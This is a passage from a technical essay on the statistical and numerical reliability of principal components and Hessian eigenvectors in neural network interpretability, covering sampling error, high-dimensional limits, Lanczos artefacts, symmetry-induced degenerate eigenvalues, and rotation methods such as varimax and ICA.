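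A less obvious weakness of the rule is that the researcher has to apply it to sample eigenvalues, and sampling pushes close eigenvalues apart. With true eigenvalues of 10 and 9 and n = 100, the average gap between the sample eigenvalues is about 2.5 instead of 1. In two dimensions, if the true eigenvalues are exactly equal, no direction in the plane is special, yet the sample eigenvalues pass the rule about 37% of the time. Doubling the error bars reduces this to about 2%. When the true gap just clears the doubled bars, the sample eigenvectors are typically rotated about 10 degrees from the true ones. There seems to be little reason to use the single bars when the purpose is to name a direction.

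Climate researchers can run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which lets them measure how often patterns with similar variance swap ranks. In *Challenges and Alternatives to Empirical Orthogonal Functions for Earth System Data*, Shields, DeSantis and colleagues looked at two South Pacific pressure patterns whose shares of the variance differ by about one percentage point in a reconstruction of past weather. They used four sets of simulations and removed the common response to outside influences such as greenhouse gases. The two patterns swapped ranks in 33% to 53% of cases, so rank alone would not have reliably identified them.

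### Correlated inputs and heavy tails

These formulas assume independent inputs, but activations are seldom independent. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and style, and rollouts (complete responses sampled from a model) share a prompt, so each additional one adds less information than an independent input would. The usual correction replaces n with an effective sample size n*, the number of independent inputs that would give the same error.

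For a sequence in which the correlation between positions starts at r for neighbours and decays geometrically with distance,

n* = n(1 − r²)/(1 + r²)

Quadrelli and colleagues took this formula from *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field* (Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues, 1999). The formula squares the correlation because the coupling is an average of products of two scores. If two independent scores each correlate at r between neighbouring samples, their product correlates at r². The correction was mild for the pressure data, where 168 winter months counted as about 150 in the lower atmosphere and about 110 in the stratosphere. It is severe when scores change slowly from token to token. At r = 0.9, 10,000 consecutive tokens count as about 1,050 independent ones.

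The same reasoning covers inputs that come in clusters. Suppose there are m tokens from each text, and any two tokens from the same text have scores that correlate at ρ. Then

n* = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

With 100 texts of 500 tokens each and ρ = 0.3, the 50,000 tokens have an effective sample size n* of about 1,100. As ρ approaches 1, n* falls to 100, the number of texts. Each pair of components has its own n*, since ρ² is the product of the two components' correlations. If one component tracks a text's language and the other its genre, neither varies much within the text, so n* for that pair is close to the number of texts. Medical data have the same problem. One dataset in *Anchoring the Eigengap* (Dhinagar, Chhatbar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how many directions one can recover from a network's representations of brain scans, contains 4,098 scans of only 1,188 people.

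Averaging the activations over a whole response reduces the noise in that response's vector, but 200 such averages still give an n of at most 200.

Heavy tails have a similar effect. The variance of the coupling depends on the average of the squared product of the scores, and a few extreme inputs can account for most of that average. The multivariate t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a standard model of heavy-tailed data, triples the variance, so 3,000 inputs give the same precision as 1,000 Gaussian ones. With four degrees of freedom or fewer, the variance is infinite and the formula fails.

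One remedy, which Feng discusses at length, is to rescale every centred vector to length 1 before computing the covariance. This limits how much any single input can contribute. If the distribution is elliptical, meaning that its contours of equal density are ellipsoids with the same shape and centre, rescaling preserves the eigenvectors and their order. The enormous activations that some language models produce at the first token of a text don't fit that assumption, because they form a separate cluster far from everything else. Rescaling would weaken their influence, but it might also change the eigenvectors.

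### When there are as many dimensions as inputs

The classical formula assumes that n is much larger than d, the number of coordinates. Language models have thousands of activation coordinates, and interpretability researchers often have fewer inputs than that. The standard model for this situation has one signal direction v in otherwise uniform noise:

Σ = I + ℓvvᵀ

The top eigenvalue is 1 + ℓ, all the others are 1, and the eigengap is ℓ. Write γ for d/n.

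When the data contain no signal, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the nonzero sample eigenvalues spread out between about (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)². *PCA in High Dimensions* (Johnstone and Paul, 2018) gives an example with 100 equal eigenvalues whose sample versions range over a factor of ten. With d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, the upper edge is 9.1, so a principal component can have nine times the average variance per coordinate even when the data have no preferred direction.

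When there is a signal, everything depends on whether ℓ exceeds √γ. Mathematicians call this threshold the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Below it, the top sample eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise, and as d and n grow together the top sample eigenvector becomes perpendicular to v. Above it, the top sample eigenvalue separates from the noise and approaches (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ), and the squared cosine of the angle between the sample eigenvector and v approaches

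(1 − γ/ℓ²)/(1 + γ/ℓ)

An example in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) has 500 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, so the threshold is 0.71. In a histogram of the sample eigenvalues, a signal of ℓ = 0.5 is invisible, while ℓ = 1.5 produces an eigenvalue that is clearly separate from the rest. Yet by the formula above, the sample eigenvector for ℓ = 1.5 is still about 40 degrees from the true direction.

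The estimate is worse at the size of a language model. With d = 4,096, n = 1,000 and ℓ = 3, γ is 4.096 and the threshold is 2.02, so the signal is well above it. But the top sample eigenvalue is about 9.46, only slightly above the noise at 9.14. The squared cosine is 0.23, so the eigenvector is about 61 degrees from the true direction. The researcher would need about 5,900 independent inputs to reduce the angle to 30 degrees, and about 59,000 to reduce it to 10.

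These angles are closely related to the classical formula. Adding up its variances over all the noise directions gives γ(1 + ℓ)/ℓ², and the high-dimensional result can be rewritten as

tan²θ = [γ(1 + ℓ)/ℓ²] / (1 − γ/ℓ²)

The numerator is the classical sum. The denominator is close to 1 when data are plentiful and goes to zero at the threshold, where the angle reaches 90 degrees.

The example also shows that the gap in the sample can differ from the gap of the true matrix. The true eigenvalues are 4 and 1, a gap of 3, but the top sample eigenvalue is only about 0.3 above the next. With two nearly equal true eigenvalues and few dimensions, the sample gap is too large instead. In the example, the Davis–Kahan bound gives no guarantee with either the true or the sample gap, because the top eigenvalue moved from 4 to 9.46, so ‖E‖ is at least 5.46.

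Dhinagar and colleagues apply similar reasoning to neural networks. They take the sampling error to be on the order of √(d/n) and count a direction as recoverable only if its eigenvalue exceeds that threshold. This is a reasonable but weak necessary condition. In the example, the threshold is 2.02 and the true eigenvalue is 4, so the direction passes even though its estimate is 61 degrees off. The condition also compares the noise with the eigenvalue instead of the gap between eigenvalues, so two directions with large, nearly equal eigenvalues would both pass and still mix with each other.

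*Sparse PCA* (2024) reports that below the threshold, no method, PCA or otherwise, can estimate v better than chance if v is equally likely to point in any direction. A method can do better only if it uses some known structure, for example that most of v's coordinates are zero. The transition is sharp only in the limit, however. For a given d and n, the probability of losing the true direction rises gradually as the signal weakens, according to *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009).

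Uniform noise is also an idealisation. In real activations the variance usually falls off over the components, so that far fewer than d directions contribute much noise. For a rough figure that does not assume uniform noise, let p be PC1's true share of the total variance. Every other component contributes at least λₖ/(nλ₁) to the classical sum, so the typical admixture in PC1 is at least

√((1 − p)/(np))

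After Delisle and Tan excluded the first position, PC1 accounted for 3% of the variance in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. If that is the true share, the expected rotation is at least 10 degrees with 1,000 independent inputs and about 30 degrees with 100. A PC1 that accounts for half the variance could be accurate to within 6 degrees with 100 inputs, as long as PC2 is much smaller.

### How the Lanczos algorithm finds top eigenvectors

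The Hessian of Vigna and Bontemps's classifier has about 560 trillion entries, too many to write down. Multiplying it by a vector q is much cheaper, because

Hq ≈ [∇L(θ + εq) − ∇L(θ − εq)] / (2ε)

for a small step ε, and this takes only two gradient computations. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used such products on language models with up to about 120 billion parameters.

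The Lanczos algorithm needs only products of the matrix M with vectors. It starts from a random vector q₁ of length 1. At step j, it multiplies M by qⱼ, subtracts the result's components along qⱼ and qⱼ₋₁, and rescales the remainder to length 1, which gives qⱼ₊₁. Because M is symmetric, in exact arithmetic the remainder is also perpendicular to all the earlier vectors. After m steps, the coefficients from the subtractions and rescalings form an m × m matrix T, whose only nonzero entries are on the diagonal and right beside it. The eigenvalues of T, called Ritz values, approximate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M. If u is an eigenvector of T and Q has columns q₁ to qₘ, then Qu, called a Ritz vector, approximates an eigenvector of M.

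The vectors q₁ to qₘ span the same space as q₁, Mq₁, M²q₁, …, Mᵐ⁻¹q₁. Any vector in that space is a polynomial in M, of degree at most m − 1, applied to q₁. The polynomial multiplies q₁'s component along vₖ by its value at λₖ, so isolating v₁ requires a polynomial that is large at λ₁ and small at every other eigenvalue. A low-degree polynomial is enough if λ₁ is well separated from the others, but if λ₂ is very close to λ₁, the polynomial has to change steeply between them, which requires a high degree and therefore many steps.

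Suppose the top eigenvalues are 10 and 9 and the rest lie between 0 and 9. By the standard bound, about 12 Lanczos steps reduce the error in the top eigenvector a thousandfold. Power iteration, a simpler method that repeatedly multiplies a vector by M and rescales it, would take about 66 steps. If the second eigenvalue were 9.9 instead of 9, Lanczos would take about 38 steps and power iteration about 690.

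A reader can't judge whether the eigenvectors are accurate from the number of steps alone. In Vigna and Bontemps's analysis, ten steps sufficed for nine large eigenvalues and the first one of the bulk. They attribute this to the large gaps in their spectrum, not to the choice of ten. Lin takes 2k steps to approximate the top k eigenvectors of the eNTK in larger models. That may be enough if those eigenvalues are well separated, but it can't be enough for every spectrum.

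Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021) note in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* that, in exact arithmetic, at most one Ritz value approximates each eigenvalue of M. If an eigenvalue is repeated, the corresponding Ritz vector converges to the part of q₁ that lies in the eigenspace. A different random start therefore gives a different vector, and nothing in the output indicates that the eigenspace has more than one dimension. Nearly equal eigenvalues behave the same way until the algorithm has run long enough to separate them.

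### Repeated copies

Rounding errors keep the vectors from staying perpendicular. The algorithm explicitly makes each new vector perpendicular only to the previous two, so it doesn't remove the small components along older vectors that rounding reintroduces.

Christopher Paige showed in the 1970s that rounding errors make the Lanczos vectors lose their perpendicularity just as a Ritz value converges to an eigenvalue. Rounding then reintroduces the eigenvector that the algorithm has already found, later multiplications amplify it, and the algorithm finds it again. As a result, the output contains two or more nearly identical Ritz values where M has a single eigenvalue. *A simple stability analysis of the Lanczos algorithm in finite precision arithmetic* (Chen, 2026) gives a short proof of Paige's result and an example with a 64-row matrix. In that example, within 30 steps in single precision,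 the coefficients in T differ from their exact values by many orders of magnitude more than the rounding error.

These copies can mislead a researcher who is looking for near-degenerate eigenvalues, because they look like a tight group. They also appear first at isolated, quickly converging eigenvalues, which are the ones people interpret. A simple test is to compare the Ritz vectors, since copies usually give almost the same vector, while the eigenvectors of distinct eigenvalues are perpendicular.

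The algorithm is still useful despite this. Anne Greenbaum proved in 1989 that the computed T is what Lanczos would produce in exact arithmetic for a larger matrix, whose eigenvalues all lie very close to those of M. So the eigenvalues' positions can be trustworthy even when the number of copies of each is wrong.

Reorthogonalisation fixes this by subtracting from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones. Vigna and Bontemps do this at every step. It takes a lot of memory, because every earlier vector has to stay available. For a model with 120 billion parameters, a single vector in 32-bit precision takes 480 gigabytes. On their largest model, Granziol and Juarev therefore ran ten steps without reorthogonalisation and kept only the vectors that the next step needed. They saw no obvious artefacts, which is plausible for so short a run. But they were estimating the overall distribution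 of eigenvalues, and without the stored vectors they had no Ritz vectors to interpret.

The products also contain errors, which Granziol and Juarev estimate at about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. The step ε matters too, because a large step blurs the curvature and a small one magnifies rounding errors. For a language model with 160 million parameters, they found clear outliers for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the outliers disappeared and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. Their rule for the best step in 32-bit arithmetic gives 10⁻³ to 10⁻², which includes a value where the outliers disappeared, so trying several steps is safer than relying on the rule.

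### Checking a computed eigenvector

Fortunately, a researcher can check the numerical accuracy of any proposed eigenvector with one more product. Let y be a vector of length 1, let μ = yᵀMy, and compute the residual

r = My − μy

which is zero if y is an exact eigenvector. The component of r along vₖ is (λₖ − μ) times the component of y along vₖ. If g is the distance from μ to the nearest eigenvalue other than the one y is meant to match, the squares of these components add up to at least g² sin²θ, and so

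sin θ ≤ ‖r‖/g

This is the Davis–Kahan argument with the residual in place of the perturbation. In exact arithmetic, Lanczos gives ‖r‖ without another matrix–vector product, as the last coefficient β times the absolute value of the last entry of u.

The residual has to be divided by the eigengap to bound the angle between a computed vector and the true eigenvector. A vector halfway between two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 10 and 9.99 is 45 degrees from both, but its residual is only 0.005. For the fourth eigenvector of Vigna and Bontemps's classifier, whose eigengap is 67.2, even a residual of 1 would put the computed vector within about 1 degree of the true one.

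Many solvers let the user set a tolerance instead. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) describes Hessian eigenvectors computed with a tolerance of 10⁻³ on the eigenvalues, and includes a warning that eigenvectors may be unreliable when eigenvalues differ by less than that. They can also be unreliable when the gap is larger, because the error in μ grows with the square of the angle, so an eigenvalue converges long before its eigenvector. With a gap of 0.01, ten times the tolerance, the estimate of the top eigenvalue can be correct to 0.001 while the estimate of its eigenvector is still 18 degrees off.

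### An exact eigenvector of the wrong matrix

A tiny residual shows that y is an eigenvector of the matrix the solver worked on. In practice, that matrix is the Hessian of a mini-batch, a limited set of examples, and its eigenvectors can differ substantially from those of the full-data Hessian. Running Lanczos again on the same batch from another random start tests only the numerical error, so measuring the sampling error requires a different batch.

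*Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning methods for language models, uses 100 Lanczos steps with a tolerance of 0.005, 32-bit arithmetic and reorthogonalisation. A separate test in the study showed that about 500 training examples were enough for a stable Hessian estimate. Granziol and Juarev likewise found that using 30 times as much data hardly changed the spectrum of their 160-million-parameter model. However, the fine-tuning study was estimating the largest eigenvalue, and Granziol and Juarev compared spectra. Eigenvectors can change direction while eigenvalues stay the same, so neither result establishes that 500 examples, or any other number, are enough to estimate a Hessian eigenvector.

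The angle between the computed eigenvector and the full-data eigenvector is at most the sum of the numerical angle and the sampling angle. If sampling accounts for 20 degrees and the solver for 1, more Lanczos steps can gain at most 1 degree, so it is better to use the extra computation on a larger batch. The batch must stay fixed throughout a run. If each matrix-vector product used new examples, the matrix would change at every step, and the Ritz vectors would no longer approximate the eigenvectors of any single Hessian.

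## What can be read from a group of nearly equal eigenvalues?

More data and computation help to separate two eigenvalues only if the true eigenvalues differ. Often they are equal, because a symmetry of the data or the task forces them to be. Suppose the rows and columns of a matrix M stand for words, and some relabelling of the words leaves M unchanged. Write S for the permutation matrix that carries out the relabelling. Then SM = MS, so if Mv = λv,

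M(Sv) = S(Mv) = λ(Sv)

The relabelled vector Sv is therefore an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Unless Sv is v or −v, the eigenvalue is repeated, and its eigenvectors can be rotated freely. The same argument applies beyond words. For example, interchangeable classes can give a Hessian equal eigenvalues, and modular addition can give a gradient kernel pairs of sines and cosines.

No amount of data will remove this ambiguity. But an analyst who knows the symmetry can predict which directions belong together.

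### Months on a circle

Language models tend to represent the twelve months as points around a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and Pᵢ the frequency of word i. Their matrix has entries

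Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

which are positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Simple embedding methods such as word2vec approximately compute the top eigenvectors of this matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval d between them, counted around the year, so that December is as close to January as January is to February. Write C(d) for that entry. Each row of the matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, and mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Number the months from 0 to 11 and try the vector with entries cos(2πkj/12), a wave that completes k cycles a year. Multiplying it by the matrix gives, for month i,

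sum over d of C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/12)

If we expand the cosine, the terms with sines cancel because C(d) = C(−d). What remains is cos(2πki/12) times

λₖ = sum over d of C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₖ. The same calculation with a sine wave gives the same λₖ. Each frequency from 1 to 5 therefore has a pair of eigenvectors with one eigenvalue. The two remaining eigenvectors have no partner. One is constant, and centring removes it. The other alternates between 1 and −1, so shifting it by a month only changes its sign.

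In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that C(d) falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, so slower waves have larger eigenvalues. The top two components are therefore the pair with one cycle a year, and they place month j at an angle of 30j degrees. This determines the order and spacing of the months, but not the axes. PC1 might run from January to July, which an analyst might name "winter versus summer", but an axis from April to October would be an equally valid eigenvector. For this reason, Karkada and colleagues state their result only up to rotations and reflections within each pair.

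A plot of the first three components shows the circle and only one direction from the pair with two cycles a year, which bends the circle into a saddle. Any direction from that pair would give a saddle, but which months lie at its high points depends on the arbitrary choice of the third axis.

Historical years don't have this problem, because all the eigenvalues differ in the model that Karkada and colleagues use for them. A sequence with two ends cannot be shifted onto itself. Reversing the order of the years does leave the idealised matrix unchanged, but each eigenvector either stays the same or changes sign.

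They tested the predictions on 3.37 million Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The circle appeared in word embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". For the word embeddings, they computed the principal components without "May", because its use as a verb distorts its position. They also set every month–month entry of the matrix to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months around a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "hurricane", are seasonal, and their co-occurrences with the months carry the same information. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

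The eigengap explains this robustness. In a model with N seasonal words, the gaps between successive pairs of eigenvalues grow in proportion to N. The perturbation changes only 144 entries, each by at most 2, so its norm is at most 24 however large N is. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the plane spanned by each pair of eigenvectors hardly moves when N is large, though the eigenvectors may rotate within it.

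In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the circle in a smaller corpus of 17 million words. After filtering out most uses of "may" as a verb, they found eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the yearly pair, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the next pair. Neighbouring months were a median of 31 degrees apart in the first plane and 66 in the second, against predictions of 30 and 60. After they fitted one rotation or reflection per plane, the average cosine between predicted and observed positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months.

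The eigenvalues 2.17 and 1.59 differ noticeably, so the symmetry is only approximate in this corpus. The difference may be noise from limited text, or it may reflect real irregularities in how people write about the months. If the irregularities are real and large enough, another corpus of the same kind would give nearly the same axes. An analyst could then interpret PC1 by itself as a description of how the text departs from the symmetry. Storan and colleagues resampled the corpus to put error bars on the eigenvalues. Settling the question would also require comparing the eigenvectors across resamples, because noise pushes even equal eigenvalues apart.

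### Splits at the same level of a taxonomy

In Nava and Wyart's small example tree, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The entry of the matrix M for two words is f(d), where d is the number of steps between them in the tree. One eigenvector of M is 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for the other words. Each of the other five words is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so multiplying this vector by M gives 0 for those words. It gives f(0) − f(2) for "bird" and the negative of this for "fish", so the eigenvalue is f(0) − f(2). The corresponding vector for "flower" and "tree" has the same eigenvalue, because swapping the plant and animal branches leaves every distance unchanged.

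Nava and Wyart fitted f(d) = 1.967e^(−1.235d) to co-occurrences in Wikipedia. With this function, the seven-word tree has the following leading eigenvalues:

| Component | Eigenvalue | What the eigenvector contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | nothing: all seven words have the same sign |
| 2 | 2.71 | plants and animals |
| 3 and 4 | 1.80 | bird and fish; flower and tree |
| 5 | 1.73 | "organism" and the four most specific words |

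The third and fourth eigenvalues are far below the second but only 0.07 above the fifth. The symmetry makes the eigenvalues within the pair equal but doesn't guarantee a gap around the pair. Noise in real text may not have this symmetry, so even a small error could mix the fifth eigenvector into the plane. An analyst's third component might then combine both splits with a contrast between general and specific words.

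For their main test, Nava and Wyart drew trees of 15 words from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. They used 21 words as the top of the tree and sampled up to 5,000 trees for each. In such a tree, the four splits at the lowest level share one eigenvalue, so individual predicted and observed eigenvectors could disagree even if the theory were exactly right. Nava and Wyart therefore computed the overlap between the top k predicted and observed eigenvectors for every k from 1 to 15. They then summed the differences between these overlaps and the chance level, k/15.

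This removes most of the ambiguity, but some remains when the first k eigenvectors include only part of a group. In the seven-word tree with k = 3, the third vector might be "bird versus fish" for one matrix and "flower versus tree" for the other. The overlap would then be 2/3, although it is 1 for both k = 2 and k = 4. Summing over every k can therefore understate the agreement. Using only those k where the predicted spectrum has a clear gap after the kth eigenvalue would reduce this problem.

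The overlaps were higher than when Nava and Wyart shuffled the words, either across the whole vocabulary or only within each tree. This held for word embeddings and for the output vectors of Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model, with one vector for each token it can produce. It also held for most of the 144 top words that allow a smaller tree of seven words. The agreement was much weaker in activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, with a single word or term as the prompt. The theory therefore has good support for word vectors, but less for the activations a model computes from them.

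### Larger groups

Storan and colleagues extend the argument from shifts around a circle to symmetries in general. The space splits into subspaces, and the symmetry operations mix directions only within the same subspace. If a subspace can't be split further in this way, all its directions share one eigenvalue, which is repeated at least as many times as the subspace has dimensions. On a sphere, if the similarity of two points depends only on the angle between them, the eigenvalues come in groups of three, five, seven and so on.

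They looked for these groups in the activations that Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, produced for 188 stars and constellations. The predicted groups of three and five appeared in order, but the group of three was spread over the first four components because PC1 largely separated stars from constellations. So they searched the first four components for the three-dimensional subspace that best matched true positions in the sky, and found an average cosine of 0.92. Searching a larger space makes an accidental match more likely, so they repeated the whole search with shuffled objects, and the average cosine was 0.12. The groups appeared in the same order in five of the seven models they examined.

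### Readings that do not depend on the axes

If a large enough gap separates the group from the other eigenvalues, an analyst can safely interpret anything that does not depend on the choice of perpendicular axes within the group's subspace. The most basic such quantity is the projector VVᵀ, which determines how much of each item's vector lies in the subspace, as well as the distances and angles between the items' projections. An analyst can therefore say that January lies opposite July in the month plane, but not that January has the highest score on PC1, because that score depends on the choice of axes.

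Ablating the whole group also has the same effect whichever axes the solver returned, and an ordinary least-squares probe that uses all the group's scores makes the same predictions. A probe that penalizes the sum of its absolute weights depends on the axes, because rotating them changes the penalty.

If a theory predicts a subspace, the analyst can measure how much of the observed group lies inside it. Storan and colleagues did this for the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving all the chords up or down in pitch, or turning them upside down, leaves their co-occurrences roughly unchanged, and this symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in the matrix entries. For an observed plane with perpendicular unit axes v₁ and v₂, and the projector P onto a predicted subspace, they computed

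½(‖Pv₁‖² + ‖Pv₂‖²)

This is half the trace of the product of P and the plane's projector, so rotating v₁ and v₂ within the plane doesn't change it. The value was 0.958 for the leading plane and about 0.17 for a random plane. In the leading plane, the chords follow the circle of fifths, a standard ordering in music theory.

A plane is sometimes easier to name than its axes. "Time of year" describes the month plane better than "winter versus summer" describes either of its axes. But the best available name for the taxonomy plane is something like "splits within plants and within animals", and an analyst may reasonably want separate axes for plants and animals.

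### Choosing axes for sparsity

To get separate axes, the analyst has to add a criterion for choosing them. A paper should state which criterion it used, because whatever distinguishes the chosen axes comes from that criterion.

Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1930s, when they began looking for separate abilities behind correlated test scores. Their most popular method is varimax, which Kaiser published in 1958. Let U be a table of scores with one row per item and k perpendicular columns of length 1. Varimax finds the rotation R that maximizes the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of UR. A rotation doesn't change the sum of squares in a row, so the sum of fourth powers is larger when each row has one large entry and the rest are near zero.

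In the plane of the third and fourth taxonomy components, this criterion favors the axes "bird versus fish" and "flower versus tree". Each of the four words has a score of ±1/√2 on one of these axes and 0 on the other, so the fourth powers sum to 1. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, each word has a score of ±1/2 on both axes and the sum drops to 1/2. For the twelve months on a circle of radius 1, the sum is exactly 9 for every rotation, so varimax has no basis for choosing a pair of axes, but the software will still return one.

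Critics of factor rotation made a more general objection, based on Anderson and Rubin's 1956 result that all rotations fit the data equally well if the underlying factors are Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, reply with Maxwell's 1860 theorem that the joint distribution of independent variables is unchanged by rotation only if they are Gaussian. Independent non-Gaussian factors therefore leave some trace of their axes in the data.

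Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers such factors if they are independent and have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for heavy-tailed distributions. A factor that is exactly zero for more than five sixths of the items always has a kurtosis above 3. The month scores fail this condition because their kurtosis is 1.5. Even when both conditions hold, the signs of the factors remain arbitrary. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) points out that their order is also arbitrary unless something else distinguishes them, such as different kurtoses.

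Factors that are only slightly non-Gaussian require much more data. For k factors with kurtosis κ, *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sufficient sample size n, up to a constant, as the larger of

k log n / (κ − 3)² and k² log² n / (κ − 3)

If κ falls from 4 to 3.1, the first expression grows a hundredfold and the second tenfold, apart from the logarithms.

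An analyst can look for suitable structure before rotating. Rohe and Zeng plotted the principal components of 300,000 New York Times articles against one another and saw streaks of points radiating from the centre at an angle to the axes. Varimax rotated the axes to line up with the streaks. They had first removed 12 of the 50 leading components because a relatively small number of articles dominated them. This precaution is sensible because a few extreme items can produce fourth powers large enough to determine the rotation by themselves. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) uses a formal test instead of visual inspection. Before applying varimax, it uses a bootstrap to check that embeddings from CLIP, a model that links images and text, have some structure that depends on direction.

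### Choosing axes for independence

Independent component analysis (ICA) begins by whitening the data, which means rescaling every principal component to variance 1. All the eigenvalues of the covariance are then equal, so ICA turns the whole space into a single group and discards the information that PCA uses to order its components. It then searches for the rotation that makes the scores as non-Gaussian as possible.

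ICA assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources, at most one of which is Gaussian. Two Gaussian sources form a perfectly round cloud after whitening, so no statistic can recover their axes. In a finite sample, some direction will look less Gaussian than the others by chance. The algorithm may converge to that direction, but a new sample would give a different one.

Scores can also fail to be independent when the axes look sensible. In the taxonomy plane, a word with a nonzero score on "bird versus fish" always scores zero on "flower versus tree". The scores are uncorrelated but not independent, so the argument for these axes depends on sparsity.

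Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to three language models, using a million activations per layer. On raw activations from GPT-2 Small, ICA met a standard convergence rule in only 2 of the 12 layers. Rescaling each activation vector to length 1, which limits the influence of the few enormous ones, raised this to 8. It rose to 10 when they also accepted layers in which about 95% of the components had settled. Convergence only means that the rotation has stopped changing on one set of activations, so the axes still need checking on another set and from another starting point.

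In tests of how well a few components can predict a property of the text, ICA consistently did better than PCA. This is good evidence that departure from a Gaussian is a more useful guide to readable features than variance, but it would not justify naming the original principal components.

### Choosing axes with labels

The analyst can also rotate the axes to match something already known, as Storan and colleagues did when they aligned the observed month plane with the predicted one. More commonly, an analyst regresses a label on the scores in the group and takes the direction that best predicts the label.

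This assumes that the labels are accurate and that the analyst chose them before looking at the plane. It fails easily when the group is large and the items are few, because even randomly shuffled labels give an average R² (the share of variance explained) of k/(n − 1) for n items and k dimensions. That is 0.18 for twelve months in a plane, and 0.34 for 30 items in ten dimensions. The analyst therefore needs to compare the fit with the fits from shuffled labels, or test it on items that weren't used to choose the direction.

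A label can fit an axis very well without setting that axis apart from others in the same plane. In the northern hemisphere, day length peaks in June and temperature about a month later. Both follow a yearly wave closely, so they would match axes about 30 degrees apart in the month plane. Someone studying day length or temperature could reasonably choose the matching axis, but the eigenvalues give no reason to say that the model represents one and not the other.

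## Are the top Hessian eigenvectors of a network stable?

In small image classifiers, the top Hessian eigenvectors often span a stable subspace, but the individual eigenvectors inside it are much less reproducible. The subspace usually has C − 1 dimensions, where C is the number of classes, and reflects how the average gradients of the classes differ. In large language models, researchers have measured eigenvalues, but these cannot show whether the eigenvectors are stable.

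### Where the outliers come from

Vigna and Bontemps credit Sagun and colleagues (2017) with first identifying the split of the Hessian's eigenvalues into a bulk and a few outliers. Ghorbani and colleagues confirmed the split in 2019 by estimating the whole spectral density, and in 2020 Papyan linked the outliers to the classes. A problem with C classes typically has about C − 1 outliers. In 2018, Gur-Ari and colleagues argued that the subspace spanned by the outliers' eigenvectors settles early in training and then hardly moves.

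For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the Hessian is the sum of two matrices. One contains the second derivatives of the network's outputs, weighted by its prediction errors, so it tends to shrink as the network fits its training data. The other is the Fisher information matrix,

F = average over inputs x and labels y of ∇log p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ

where the labels are random draws from the network's own predicted probabilities. Papyan found that the Hessian's top eigenvectors come from F.

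F is an average of products of gradients, and gradients come in groups. Most pictures of ships call for similar changes to the weights, and most pictures of frogs call for different ones. Liao and Kyrillidis make this precise with a simpler matrix, the covariance of the gradients computed with the true labels. Write g_c for the average gradient over class c, g for the average over all inputs, and n_c/n for the class's share of the data. The gradient covariance is then

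sum over c of (n_c/n)(g_c − g)(g_c − g)ᵀ + average covariance within the classes

The weighted sum of the C vectors g_c − g is zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions and the first term has at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. If the class averages differ by much more than the gradients vary along any one direction within a class, these eigenvalues are outliers and the second term forms the bulk.

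This argument explains the subspace but does not determine individual eigenvectors within it. If all classes are the same size and the vectors g_c − g have equal length r and make equal angles with one another, the first term has C − 1 equal eigenvalues, r²/(C − 1), and any set of perpendicular axes in the subspace is a valid set of eigenvectors for them. Real classes are not this symmetric, so the eigenvalues differ, but the argument does not guarantee large gaps between them.

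Other researchers have warned that the gradient covariance and the Hessian can have different properties, so Liao and Kyrillidis measured how well their top subspaces agree. In two of the three ten-class networks they trained, the top nine directions of the Hessian, the top nine of the gradient covariance and the span of the class averages almost coincided. They leave open why the span of the class averages matches the Hessian's top subspace so closely.

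### Does the subspace settle during training?

The usual evidence that a subspace has settled is a high overlap between successive checkpoints, but small steps can produce this by themselves. Suppose that moving the parameters by one unit changes the Hessian by at most L in operator norm. Moving from θ to θ′ is then a perturbation of size at most L‖θ − θ′‖, and the Davis–Kahan bound gives

overlap ≥ 1 − (2L‖θ − θ′‖/δ)²

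where δ is the eigengap below the subspace. Halving the learning rate roughly halves the distance between checkpoints, which cuts the largest possible loss of overlap to a quarter.

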